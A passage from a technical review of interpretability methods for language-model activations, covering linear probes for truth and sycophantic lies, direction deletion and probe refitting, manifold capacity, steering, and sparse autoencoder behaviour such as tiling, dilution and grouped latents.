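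The remaining possibility is that the directions are separate. A single probe trained on all the kinds of text together did about as well on each kind as the best individual probe. The team concludes that general truth directions exist, but a joint probe can also succeed by adding up separate directions, as in the example with 200 tasks.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. They deleted the joint probe's direction, trained a new joint probe, and repeated this until they had five perpendicular directions, all of which worked well on every kind of text. If each kind had only one direction, and these were all perpendicular and equally strong, deleting their sum would leave remainders that add up to zero. Any new direction that classified one kind correctly would then classify another backwards. The kinds must therefore share directions, or each must have several. After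 deleting four of the general directions, the team still found others that worked for one kind of text and were close to chance on the rest.

The best explanation is therefore that the five ordinary kinds of truth share directions, while sycophantic lying depends largely on its own direction. Some of this separation comes from post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model, but 0.62 in the chat version. The training set for a probe meant to detect sycophantic lies should therefore include examples of them.

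The team also told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements counted as lies. A probe trained on this data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. As in the brain recordings described earlier, a score this far below chance suggests that the probe found a related direction with its sign reversed.

### Comparing the directions of two probes

The cosine between two probes' weights is a poor guide to whether they measure the same thing. Suppose activations vary only along the first of three coordinates, and two probes have weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Their cosine is 0.1, yet their readings differ only by a constant. Middle layers have many directions along which activations barely vary. In the truthfulness data, the effective dimension was below 100 out of 8,192.

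Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, recommend weighting the cosine by the covariance matrix Σ of the target texts' activations:

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

This is the correlation between the readings of probes u and v on those texts. To predict how well u will transfer, v should be a probe trained on the target task. In their experiments with three models and 24 datasets, the weighted cosine predicted the AUROC after transfer with an R² above 0.93, while the R² for the ordinary cosine was as low as 0.06. When the target task is easy to separate, the theoretical correlation is s/√(4 + s²). The sycophancy score of 0.55 would correspond to a correlation of 0.09.

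The method needs labelled target texts to train v, and anyone who has those can test u on them directly. Its main use is to show whether two probes with different weights measure different things. It works less well for difference-of-means probes, for which R² fell to 0.79.

### Choosing the training texts

To make a probe general, varying the source of its training texts helps more than varying their style. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that, in medical question answering, changing the corpus reduced probe performance more than changing the register (how formal the language is) or the medical specialty, even when both corpora consisted of exam questions. So 200 texts from each of ten sources would usually make a better training set than 2,000 from one. Holding out each source in turn then shows whether the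 probe works on a new source.

The final words should also vary, because a probe trained within one of the word clouds that Osman and colleagues found may pick up a direction that matters only in that cloud.

Good transfer can mislead when the same words go with the same labels in both datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes a "transfer floor" to detect this. A researcher trains a second classifier on the wording of the source texts, not on activations, and tests it unchanged on the target texts. Its score is the floor, and the probe's score matters only insofar as it is higher. For most of the published true-or-false datasets the paper examines, wording alone gives a score close to chance, which strengthens the case for truth directions.

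Wording is a more serious problem in other cases. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-0.6B to separate 200 reasoning questions from 200 factual ones. The best probe was 99.75% accurate, but a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 96%, so the probe might be detecting the vocabulary of mathematics problems rather than reasoning.

### Deleting a direction and refitting the probe

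Researchers often test whether a model uses a probe's direction by deleting it from the activations while the model runs. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

Researchers who delete a concept's direction usually take a large drop in the model's accuracy as a sign that the model needs the concept, and a small drop as a sign that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the concept. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this assumption by training a new probe on the altered activations.

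He used small four-layer models, including transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba models (which carry information forward in a running state). The models learned to track whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, the result of a series of permutations, or how deeply brackets were nested. He tested five architectures on these three tasks, with four training runs for each combination. In 58 of the 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

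His two-coordinate example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y just as well from the second copy. Although the layer still contains y, accuracy collapses if the rest of the model uses the first copy, and nothing changes if it uses the second.

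The result depends on which direction is deleted. In the same example, the average activations for the two values of y differ along (1, 1), and deleting that direction leaves nothing to read. More generally, deleting the difference of means makes the two classes' averages equal. If the classes are the same size, logistic regression then can't improve on zero weights for those texts, because its loss is convex and its slope at zero is proportional to the difference between the averages. Jiang deleted directions taken from the probes' weights, so his result doesn't rule out making a yes-or-no concept linearly unreadable with a single deletion.

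For a stronger test, he deleted one probe direction after another until no new probe beat chance or he reached a limit of 100 directions. He measured the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that this removed, and compared it with the share removed by deleting equally many random directions. On the bit and permutation tasks, deleting one direction removed at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set removed 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random sets removed at most 3.9%. An appendix gives much larger losses from a single direction for two of the bit-counting models (19% and 32%). The size of the single-direction effect is therefore uncertain, but the refitting result doesn't depend on it.

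The stronger test is harder to pass in larger models. On the bit task, deleting up to 256 of 768 dimensions removed 71% of the above-chance accuracy of a fine-tuned Pythia-160M and 89% of that of a fine-tuned Mamba-130M, while random deletions removed 1% to 2%. But the new probes fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 cases that Jiang ran at this scale. On the bracket task, random deletions alone removed 42% of Pythia's above-chance accuracy, since they deleted a third of the layer's dimensions. Researchers should therefore report how many directions they deleted, what a new probe can still decode, and how much damage deleting random directions causes.

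### Choosing a layer

The layer where a probe reads best may not be the layer where deleting its direction does the most damage. Jiang found this on the bracket task in all three fine-tuned models that he tested:

| Model | Layer with the most accurate probe | Loss from deletion there | Layer with the largest loss | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 19% | 7 | 30% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 4% | 9 | 21% |
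| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46% |

The largest losses varied greatly between training runs, with standard deviations of 19 to 23 percentage points. The pattern also didn't appear on the other two tasks, where Pythia-160M had both peaks in its last layer and Mamba-130M had no layer with a clear loss. These deletions show how sensitive each layer is to losing a single direction, which may differ from how much the model needs the concept there.

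When several layers tie for the best probe, choosing between them can create false differences between runs. In one of Jiang's small Mamba models, two runs had their best probe at layer 2 and two at layer 3. Deletion reduced performance by 12% to 14% at layer 2 and had no effect at layer 3, so the runs appeared to vary in the average only because their probes came from different layers. Jiang uses the earliest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best.

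When a probe has to work on new kinds of text, transfer is a better criterion for choosing a layer than accuracy on the training task. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues chose layer 33 because probes there transferred best between kinds of truth. The peak of intrinsic dimension is a reasonable place to start, since the performance of Cheng's sentiment and toxicity probes levelled off there, but the height of the peak gives no information about a particular concept.

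The probe and any deletion must also use the same version of the activations, because a direction fitted to one version can be wrong for another. For Pythia's last layer, for example, a widely used software library returns the activations after a final normalisation, whereas deletions usually act before it.

### Manifold capacity

A probe may succeed because the two classes are far apart, or because it has found the one direction among thousands that separates them. Manifold capacity distinguishes these cases. Imagine projecting the activations onto a few random dimensions and asking whether a hyperplane can still separate the classes. If N\* is the smallest number of dimensions for which it usually can, the capacity for two classes is

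α = 2/N\*

In the forty-dimensional Gaussian cloud, a probe can separate favourable from unfavourable texts perfectly. But with enough texts, a random projection needs almost forty dimensions to keep the classes separable, so the capacity is only about 0.05. If the classes were two tight clusters on opposite sides of the origin, one random dimension would usually be enough, and the capacity would be at least 2.

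In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) measured capacity as Ministral 3 8B Reasoning worked step by step through 256 logical expressions. Each expression was a tree of 31 operations such as "True and False", which the model worked out in a fixed order and format. For each operation, the team grouped the activations at layer 20 by whether its result was true or false, then measured capacity and probe accuracy at the same points in every answer.

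Capacity peaked just before the model wrote an operation's result and then dropped almost to the level for random labels. It rose again when a later operation required the result. Probe accuracy stayed above 90% during the next two operations. Capacity rose and fell in the same way when the model had to decide whether applicants met conditions on age, income and savings.

They interpret high probe accuracy as a sign that the model retains a result, and high capacity as a sign that the result is ready for use. The timing supports this interpretation, as does a test in which the prompt stopped the model from writing out the earlier results. The capacity of those results still rose when they were needed, so the rise wasn't just preparation for writing them down. But a result with low capacity can still be available, because attention modules and MLPs begin with linear maps, which can pick out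 a single direction just as a probe does.

The directions that separated true from false when the model first computed a result were mostly perpendicular to the directions that separated them when it later used that result. A probe trained at one point in an answer may therefore fail at another, so its training data should include every position where it will be used.

The team's dimension estimates stayed around 10 throughout, with both TwoNN and the participation ratio. These estimates don't conflict with the higher peaks for general text, because they come from 256 examples of a single task in a fixed format.

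### The dimension of contrast differences

Someone who fits a concept direction from pairs of texts can also measure the dimension of the activation differences within the pairs. If changing the concept moved every activation along the same direction and changed nothing else, these differences would lie on a line. A high dimension means that other things change as well, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the average difference is a poor concept direction.

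Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested how well this dimension predicts the success of steering, or adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They used six models and 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. For each question, they subtracted the activation for the unwanted answer from the activation for the wanted one. They used the average difference as the steering direction and estimated the dimension of the differences with TwoNN. Their measure of steerability was how quickly the model's preference shifted towards the wanted answer as they added more of the direction.

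The dimension predicted steerability poorly, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.39 depending on the model. In the personality datasets, the correlation was negative. Steerability correlated much more strongly, at 0.69 to 0.82, with a signal-to-noise ratio, defined as the squared length of the average difference divided by the total variance within the two classes. The correlations for manifold capacity were in between, at 0.47 to 0.76.

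To find out why, they created artificial activations in superposition. Each was a sum of one target feature and 20 to 120 others, drawn from a dictionary with up to 100 times as many features as dimensions. They knew the target's true direction, so they could measure how closely the average difference matched it. The closeness of the match had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio was only weakly related to the number of active features (−0.33) and unrelated to the largest overlap between features.

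The intrinsic dimension of the differences had a correlation of 0.37 with the number of active features and −0.42 with the match to the true direction. The second correlation disappeared among simulations with the same superposition settings. Intrinsic dimension therefore provides some information about superposition, but little about whether a particular direction is right.

In the simulation, the other features were unrelated to the target, so their effects averaged out over the 400 pairs in each run. In real texts, a feature such as politeness may change together with the concept, and then adding more pairs won't remove its effect. A high signal-to-noise ratio could reflect the wrong feature, so the direction still needs a transfer test.

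### What a good probe leaves open

A probe that works along one direction doesn't show that the layer is low-dimensional, as with the Gaussian cloud. In Nabi's experiment, projecting onto one direction separated the questions as well as a probe that could use all 1,024 dimensions, but the other dimensions could still hold any amount of other information.

Further training can also change a concept's direction while leaving the concept detectable by a new probe. Nabi compared the base model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. New probes still separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but the average cosine between the old and new probe directions was only about 0.45. This is an ordinary cosine, so it may exaggerate the change. Even so, a probe fitted before further training needs retesting afterwards.

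A good probe also doesn't show that the model uses the probe's direction. When Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues steered their model along directions that worked for only one kind of truth, it became more confident in correct answers. Steering along the general truth direction made its performance slightly worse, although that direction was readable in every kind of text. After Jiang deleted 23 directions in one of the small Mamba models, no linear probe could detect whether the number of ones was odd. The model still solved the task, so it didn't need the directions that the probes had been reading. It may have kept the answer in a nonlinear form.

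## Using sparse autoencoders in a high-dimensional layer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, unlike a probe, which can only find concepts that a researcher has already labelled. The SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction represents a concept. In a high-dimensional layer, the result depends heavily on the size of the dictionary and on how many directions the SAE can use to rebuild each activation.

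### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation h into a list z of M numbers, where M is the size of the dictionary and is usually several times the number of coordinates D:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

Each entry of z is a latent. It is zero unless the activation exceeds a threshold along that latent's row of W_enc, so the encoder is in effect a set of M linear probes without labels. The decoder then adds up the dictionary's directions, weighted by the latents:

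ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Column j of W_dec is the direction that latent j contributes, usually scaled to length 1. Training minimises the average, over many activations, of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, and the sum is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy every activation exactly with 2D latents, two per coordinate (one for positive values and one for negative), and we would learn nothing about the model from the dictionary. The penalty favours reconstructions with few active latents, but it also reduces the strength of the latents that stay active. If a single latent could reconstruct an activation exactly at a strength of 1, the loss would be lowest at a strength of 1 − λ/2.

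A TopK autoencoder avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps a fixed number of the largest latents, such as 64, and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero when it falls below that threshold.

### What the settings correspond to

In the sparse-sum model of superposition, an activation combines s of F features, and its local dimension is s if those features vary continuously in strength. If a sparse autoencoder had exactly one latent for each feature, its number of active latents would equal the local dimension and its dictionary size would equal F. But the researcher chooses both settings, and a good reconstruction doesn't show that either matches the true value.

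The forty-dimensional Gaussian cloud from earlier shows how wrong the reading can be. Suppose a TopK autoencoder has 80 latents, one for each of the forty directions and one for each opposite direction, and keeps the 20 largest. The largest coordinates account for most of an activation's squared length, so the autoencoder would reconstruct about 93% of the variance, even though the cloud has forty degrees of freedom and no sparse features.

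Training a sparse autoencoder may not recover sparse features even when they exist. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports fitting 200 autoencoders to artificial activations with known features. All of them reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of features. They had about ten times as many active latents as active features, and the cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was typically only 0.5 to 0.7. The artificial features were nested, with some occurring only alongside others, which makes them especially hard to separate.

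### Covering a circle with latents

Features that span several dimensions cause a different mismatch. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, and M latents have directions spaced evenly around it. If only one latent can be active at a time, the best reconstruction of a point is its projection onto the nearest direction. For a point at an angle θ from that direction, the squared error is sin²θ. The error is largest halfway between two directions, where θ = π/M.

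| Latents | Worst squared error | Average squared error | Cosine between neighbouring directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 18% | 0 |
| 8 | 15% | 5% | 0.71 |
| 16 | 4% | 1.3% | 0.92 |
| 32 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.98 |

With 32 latents, the autoencoder reconstructs the circle well, and only one latent is active at each point. The circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and spans a two-dimensional subspace, so the total number of latents matches neither dimension. Someone who inspected the latents one by one would see 32 narrow detectors instead of a single cyclic concept.

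If two latents could be active at once, four would reconstruct every point exactly, one for the positive and one for the negative direction of each axis. A graded concept that lies along a straight line, as sentiment might, needs at most two latents, one for favourable texts and one for unfavourable ones.

The sparsity penalty can still favor adding latents. At 45° between the axes, the two active latents have a combined strength of 1.41, whereas a single latent pointing in that direction would need a strength of only 1. Averaged over the circle, the penalty is 1.27 with four latents and about 1 with many closely spaced latents. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a general version of this result for features spread evenly over a sphere. Adding any new direction within the feature's subspace lowers the loss, as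 long as the penalty is not too strong and the latents take the values that minimize the loss for each activation. The proof doesn't cover TopK autoencoders.

They also generalise the covering calculation. If a feature of length r fills part of a sphere in d dimensions, only q latents can be active for it, and q is less than d, then keeping the error below ε requires at least on the order of

(r/ε)^((d−q)/q)

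latents. For the circle, d = 2 and q = 1, so halving the error doubles this minimum. For a ten-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies it by 512 if one latent can be active and by 2 if five can. Once ten can be active, the minimum stops growing, because a set of ten axes is enough.

The bound depends on how many latents one feature can use, not on the total for the whole activation. A limit on active latents that suits low-dimensional features can therefore split higher-dimensional ones across many more latents. In Dalili and Mahdavi's tests on artificial data, a TopK autoencoder with 64 active latents per input represented a sixteen-dimensional feature mainly with about 32 latents, but with 32 active latents it spread the feature over about 647. Four-dimensional features took about 8 latents in both cases.

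### When tiling uses up the dictionary

Covering a common concept with many latents leaves fewer for rare ones. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out when this becomes a serious problem. They use "feature manifold" for a feature that takes up several dimensions, such as a circle, and treat training as dividing N latents among the features.

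An on-or-off feature needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. If all features were like this, the best dictionary would give one latent to each of the N most common features. For a feature manifold, the loss may instead keep falling as it receives more latents. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as n^−β when it has n latents. The best division gives the i-th feature a number of latents proportional to

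i^−((1+α)/(1+β))

If β is greater than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary size, N. If β is less than α, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds about five times as many features. In one of the team's simulations, where only the most common feature was a manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

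Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders behave this way. They estimate α at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from how quickly activation frequency falls across the latents of published autoencoders for Gemma 2. But in their own model the slope equals −(1+α), so the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative and put these autoencoders in the harmless case. Tiling could also have flattened the slopes by splitting common features into many rarer latents, so the slopes are weak evidence for or against this behavior.

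The effect of the manifold's shape is better evidence. On hollow spheres, where every point is equally far from the centre, the loss could keep falling as latents were added beyond 10,000. When the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about 2d latents, enough for one on each side of each axis. This is probably because a fixed threshold can't pick out the same arc at every radius. A latent with a threshold of 0.9 responds within 26° of its direction at radius 1, within 63° at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5. The circles in GPT-2 also vary in radius, so the varying-radius case is probably closer to real features.

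Michaud's team also looked for very fine tiling in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. If 32 latents were evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring directions would have a cosine of 0.98. In some of the autoencoders, only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97, and in the one they examined closely, these neighbours were never active. So fine tiling probably didn't use up much of the dictionary, at least for low-dimensional features. The results don't rule out coarse tiling, because with eight latents on a circle, neighbouring directions have a cosine of only 0.71.

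*The Geometric Wall* (2026) reports that widening the dictionary improves reconstruction little in the middle layers. In Gemma 2, the part of the error that a linear map can't predict from the activation stays roughly constant as the dictionary grows tenfold. This plateau could come from tiling of curved features, or from a large number of weak directions that are active too rarely for the autoencoder to learn latents for them.

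### Capture, shattering and dilution

A sparse autoencoder can represent the circle in two clear ways, with a few latents that together represent every point or with many that each cover one arc. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call the first "capture" and the second "shattering". They add a third, "dilution", in which many latents with overlapping ranges are active at each point, so no small group describes the whole shape.

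They tested all three on 48 artificial manifolds in 128 dimensions, with six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. Each activation was a sum of points from a few manifolds, and the autoencoders had 512 latents. Capture was best with about four active latents per activation. With fewer, the manifolds shattered, and with more, they became diluted. Activating more latents therefore isn't a safe remedy for tiling, even though the covering bound might suggest it.

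The team then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, near the end of the high-dimensional phase that Cheng and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B. They rebuilt concepts such as temperature, colours and days by adding latents one at a time, choosing the most useful at each step. The reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of dimensions that each concept occupies. Poor reconstruction by the autoencoders can't account for this, because the team kept only those that explained at least 85% of the variance. Many latents for years responded either to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, or to the decade. The team concludes that current autoencoders are in the dilution regime.

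Finding which latents belong together is harder than it seems. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, but two latents that capture a circle can be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents for colours, days and temperature. Similarity of direction failed to separate the three concepts. The two best measures were how often one latent is active when another is, and the couplings J_ij of an Ising model:

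P(a) ∝ exp(sum of J_ij aᵢaⱼ over pairs + sum of bᵢaᵢ)

Here aᵢ is +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not, and bᵢ accounts for how often it is active overall. After allowing for all the others, two latents with a positive coupling tend to be active together, while two with a negative coupling tend to exclude each other, as latents do when they cover different arcs of a circle. The comparison was a small test, with only three latents per concept. On a full dictionary, the Ising method recovered temperature, colours and political bias, and also found a group for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The team still describes grouping after training as a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the results.

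### Grouping latents during training

Subspace-aware autoencoders build groups of latents into the model. In Dalili and Mahdavi's design, each group has several directions, and the autoencoder keeps the groups with the largest overall activity. The latents in a selected group can be positive or negative, with no penalty on individual latents, so a circle can fit in a single group of two or more latents. A separate penalty discourages unnecessary dimensions within each group.

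They compared this design with three ordinary types of autoencoder on layer 7 of GPT-2. All four had 24,576 directions and 120 active latents per activation. The grouped version divided its directions into 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active for each activation.

| Measure | Grouped latents | Best ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance kept after substituting the reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
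| Absorption of first-letter features | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Absorption of concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying a family member, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Score for automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Absorption happens when a concept's main latent is weak or inactive on a text that contains the concept, and other latents represent it instead. The figures for first letters count only cases where all the main latents fall below a threshold. The figures for concept families, such as weekdays and countries, are the average share that other latents contribute.

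The grouped version keeps whole concepts together much better, but it loses about 1.3% of the model's performance, compared with 0.3% for the best ordinary autoencoder. Its lower description score partly reflects its design, because a group that responds to days, months, years and seasons is harder to describe in a sentence than a latent for Monday. The test of family members is reasonably fair, because it allowed each autoencoder at most six directions per family.

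Interventions show that the groups affect the model's output. In Mistral-7B, removing the component in the month group's subspace lowered the probability of generating a month name from 86% to 41%, while removing the component for a different concept lowered it only to 85%. However, a group's size is a poor estimate of its concept's dimension. In artificial data, the penalty reduced the effective rank of groups for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still well above 1.

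*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies a similar design to vision models and interprets the length of a group's latents as how strongly a concept is present, and their position within the group as which value the concept takes. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) studies a version that encodes and decodes with the same directions, so training fits only those directions.

### What recurs from one training run to another

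If several sets of directions reconstruct a layer's activations equally well, autoencoders trained from different random seeds may learn different latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents, with 64 of them active at a time. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if one of that run's directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

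The unstable latents mattered less. Deleting them only slightly worsened reconstruction and the model's predictions, even when the team deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for their lower activity. Word fragments appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones.

Individual unstable latents rarely recur from run to run, but the subspace they span does recur. The leading directions of one run's unstable latents described another run's unstable latents nearly as well as that run's own leading directions did. The team attributes this to the runs sharing a subspace but being free to use different axes within it, and reproduced the effect with artificial data. In that data, features that pointed in general directions recurred in almost every run, while twenty features confined to a plane recurred only about a quarter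 of the time.

The subspace in GPT-2 is still large, with an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. Part of this gap could arise because there are only about 1,600 unstable latents and about 8,600 stable ones, and even random directions have a lower effective rank when there are fewer of them. Two random subspaces that each cover 60% of a layer would also overlap heavily. Stronger evidence comes from a classifier that the team trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions. It worked almost as well on other runs as on the run it was trained on, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.7, whereas labelling every latent as unstable would score about 0.2. The unstable latents therefore occupy a recognisable part of the space, but the results don't show that each belongs to a small concept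 such as a circle.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also interprets instability as a free choice of axes within groups of latents that are active together. It predicts that the starting values and the sparsity penalty affect agreement between runs more for single directions than for subspaces. Gerasimov's comparison of autoencoder designs supports the prediction about single directions. With the ordinary sparsity penalty and about 62 active latents, only 0.3% of latents were unstable, but the autoencoder explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Among TopK autoencoders, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5% to 12%. Longer training reduced it only to about 8%.

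Stability is also a useful check on automatic descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, yet many latents still received high description scores. Shi and colleagues report a similar result from Korznikov's group, in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

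### Latents related to a text's intrinsic dimension

Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, used sparse autoencoders to study which properties of a text are associated with a high intrinsic dimension. They treated each text's token activations as a cloud of points and estimated its dimension from how the points connect at different distances. The average dimension was about 8 for scientific writing, 9 for encyclopaedia articles and 10.5 for fiction and opinion pieces.

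They then looked for latents in Gemma-2-2B whose total activity in a text correlated with this dimension. Several latents at layer 16 that respond to formal, academic writing had correlations of −0.30 to −0.36, while latents for personal and emotional writing had positive correlations. These correlations are consistent but modest, since each academic latent accounts for at most 13% of the variation. Adding a latent's direction while the model wrote changed the style as expected, which they interpret as evidence that these latents causally affect the dimension. However, the effect on the dimension could come entirely from the different words the model then wrote.

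Pedashenko and colleagues measured how the tokens within one text differ, whereas the dimension that peaks in the middle layers comes from Cheng's team, who compared the last tokens of thousands of texts. A scientific abstract that keeps repeating its technical terms can form a low-dimensional cloud of tokens even if the collection of all abstracts is high-dimensional. Pedashenko's study therefore doesn't show that fiction causes the middle peak or that academic latents reduce it. It does find the familiar gap between local and linear dimension within single texts, with a local dimension of about 10 and a linear dimension of about 60 by the team's estimate.

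### Choosing a dictionary to fit the explanation

If superposition explains the layer's high intrinsic dimension, many kinds of text share the same feature directions, so it makes sense to train one large dictionary on varied text. The main limit is the small number of examples of rare features. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens appears only 500 times in the 500 million tokens that Bhalla's team used. Enlarging the dictionary without adding data may produce more latents for common features instead of new ones for rare features.

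If activations lie in a union of task subspaces, it helps to group the latents and to train on data that cover every task of interest. In the earlier example with 200 tasks, each task would ideally have its own group of at least ten latents. With groups of six, training would have to split each task between groups. The region model that Shafran and colleagues fitted is another option, and they report that it locates the information a model uses better than earlier methods do. If the training data omit a task, the dictionary will have no directions for that task's subspace. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) cites a case in which autoencoders trained on general text had no latents for a model's refusals, while autoencoders trained on chat data had them.

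If the direction and the high dimension belong to different scales, the range of the training text matters most. A dictionary trained on passages that all end in the same noun would learn how context changes that noun's activation. It might have no directions for the differences between nouns, and this would be hard to notice because its constant b_dec would store the noun's average activation. With broad training text, differences between groups can dominate the loss, so learning the variation within each group barely lowers it.

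### Checking a trained autoencoder

An overall score can hide both kinds of failure, so researchers should compute the reconstruction error separately for each task. If an autoencoder reconstructed 199 of 200 equally common and equally variable tasks perfectly and missed the last one completely, it would still explain 99.5% of the variance. The score also depends on the baseline. In the example with 200 tasks, most of the variance comes from the distances between the tasks' centres, so a dictionary with one latent per centre would explain about 91% of the total variance but capture none of the differences between texts from the same task. It would score zero if the error were measured against the variance around each task's own average.

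Anyone who already has a sentiment probe should also run it on the reconstructions. The probe's reading splits exactly into two parts:

w·h = w·ĥ + w·(h − ĥ)

If the reconstruction error still separates favourable from unfavourable texts along the concept direction, the dictionary has missed some of the concept. This can happen even when the reconstruction is very good, because dropping a direction that holds 0.1% of the variance raises the unexplained variance by at most 0.1 percentage points.

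To find concepts that are spread over several latents, the researcher can count how often each pair is active together and compare this with the rate expected if they were independent. Pairs far above or below that rate are worth examining, since those below it may cover different parts of the same shape. The researcher can then add up the contributions of a candidate group in each of many texts and compute the principal components of these sums. For example, a ring in calendar order would identify a group for months, even if each latent looked like a detector for a single month. Latents can also be active together because two topics often occur in the same texts, so the researcher should check that the group keeps its shape when the topic changes.

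Finally, the researcher should repeat the training with several seeds. With five additional runs, a latent that recurs 95% of the time has a 77% chance of appearing in all five, and one that recurs 5% of the time has the same chance of appearing in none. Even if a latent doesn't recur, the subspace spanned by its group may. To test this, the researcher should compare the group's subspace across runs and, as with task subspaces, use a baseline, in this case the subspace spanned by the same number of latents drawn at random from each run. If the group's subspace recurs more reliably than this baseline, the researcher should interpret the group as a whole rather than name its individual latents.
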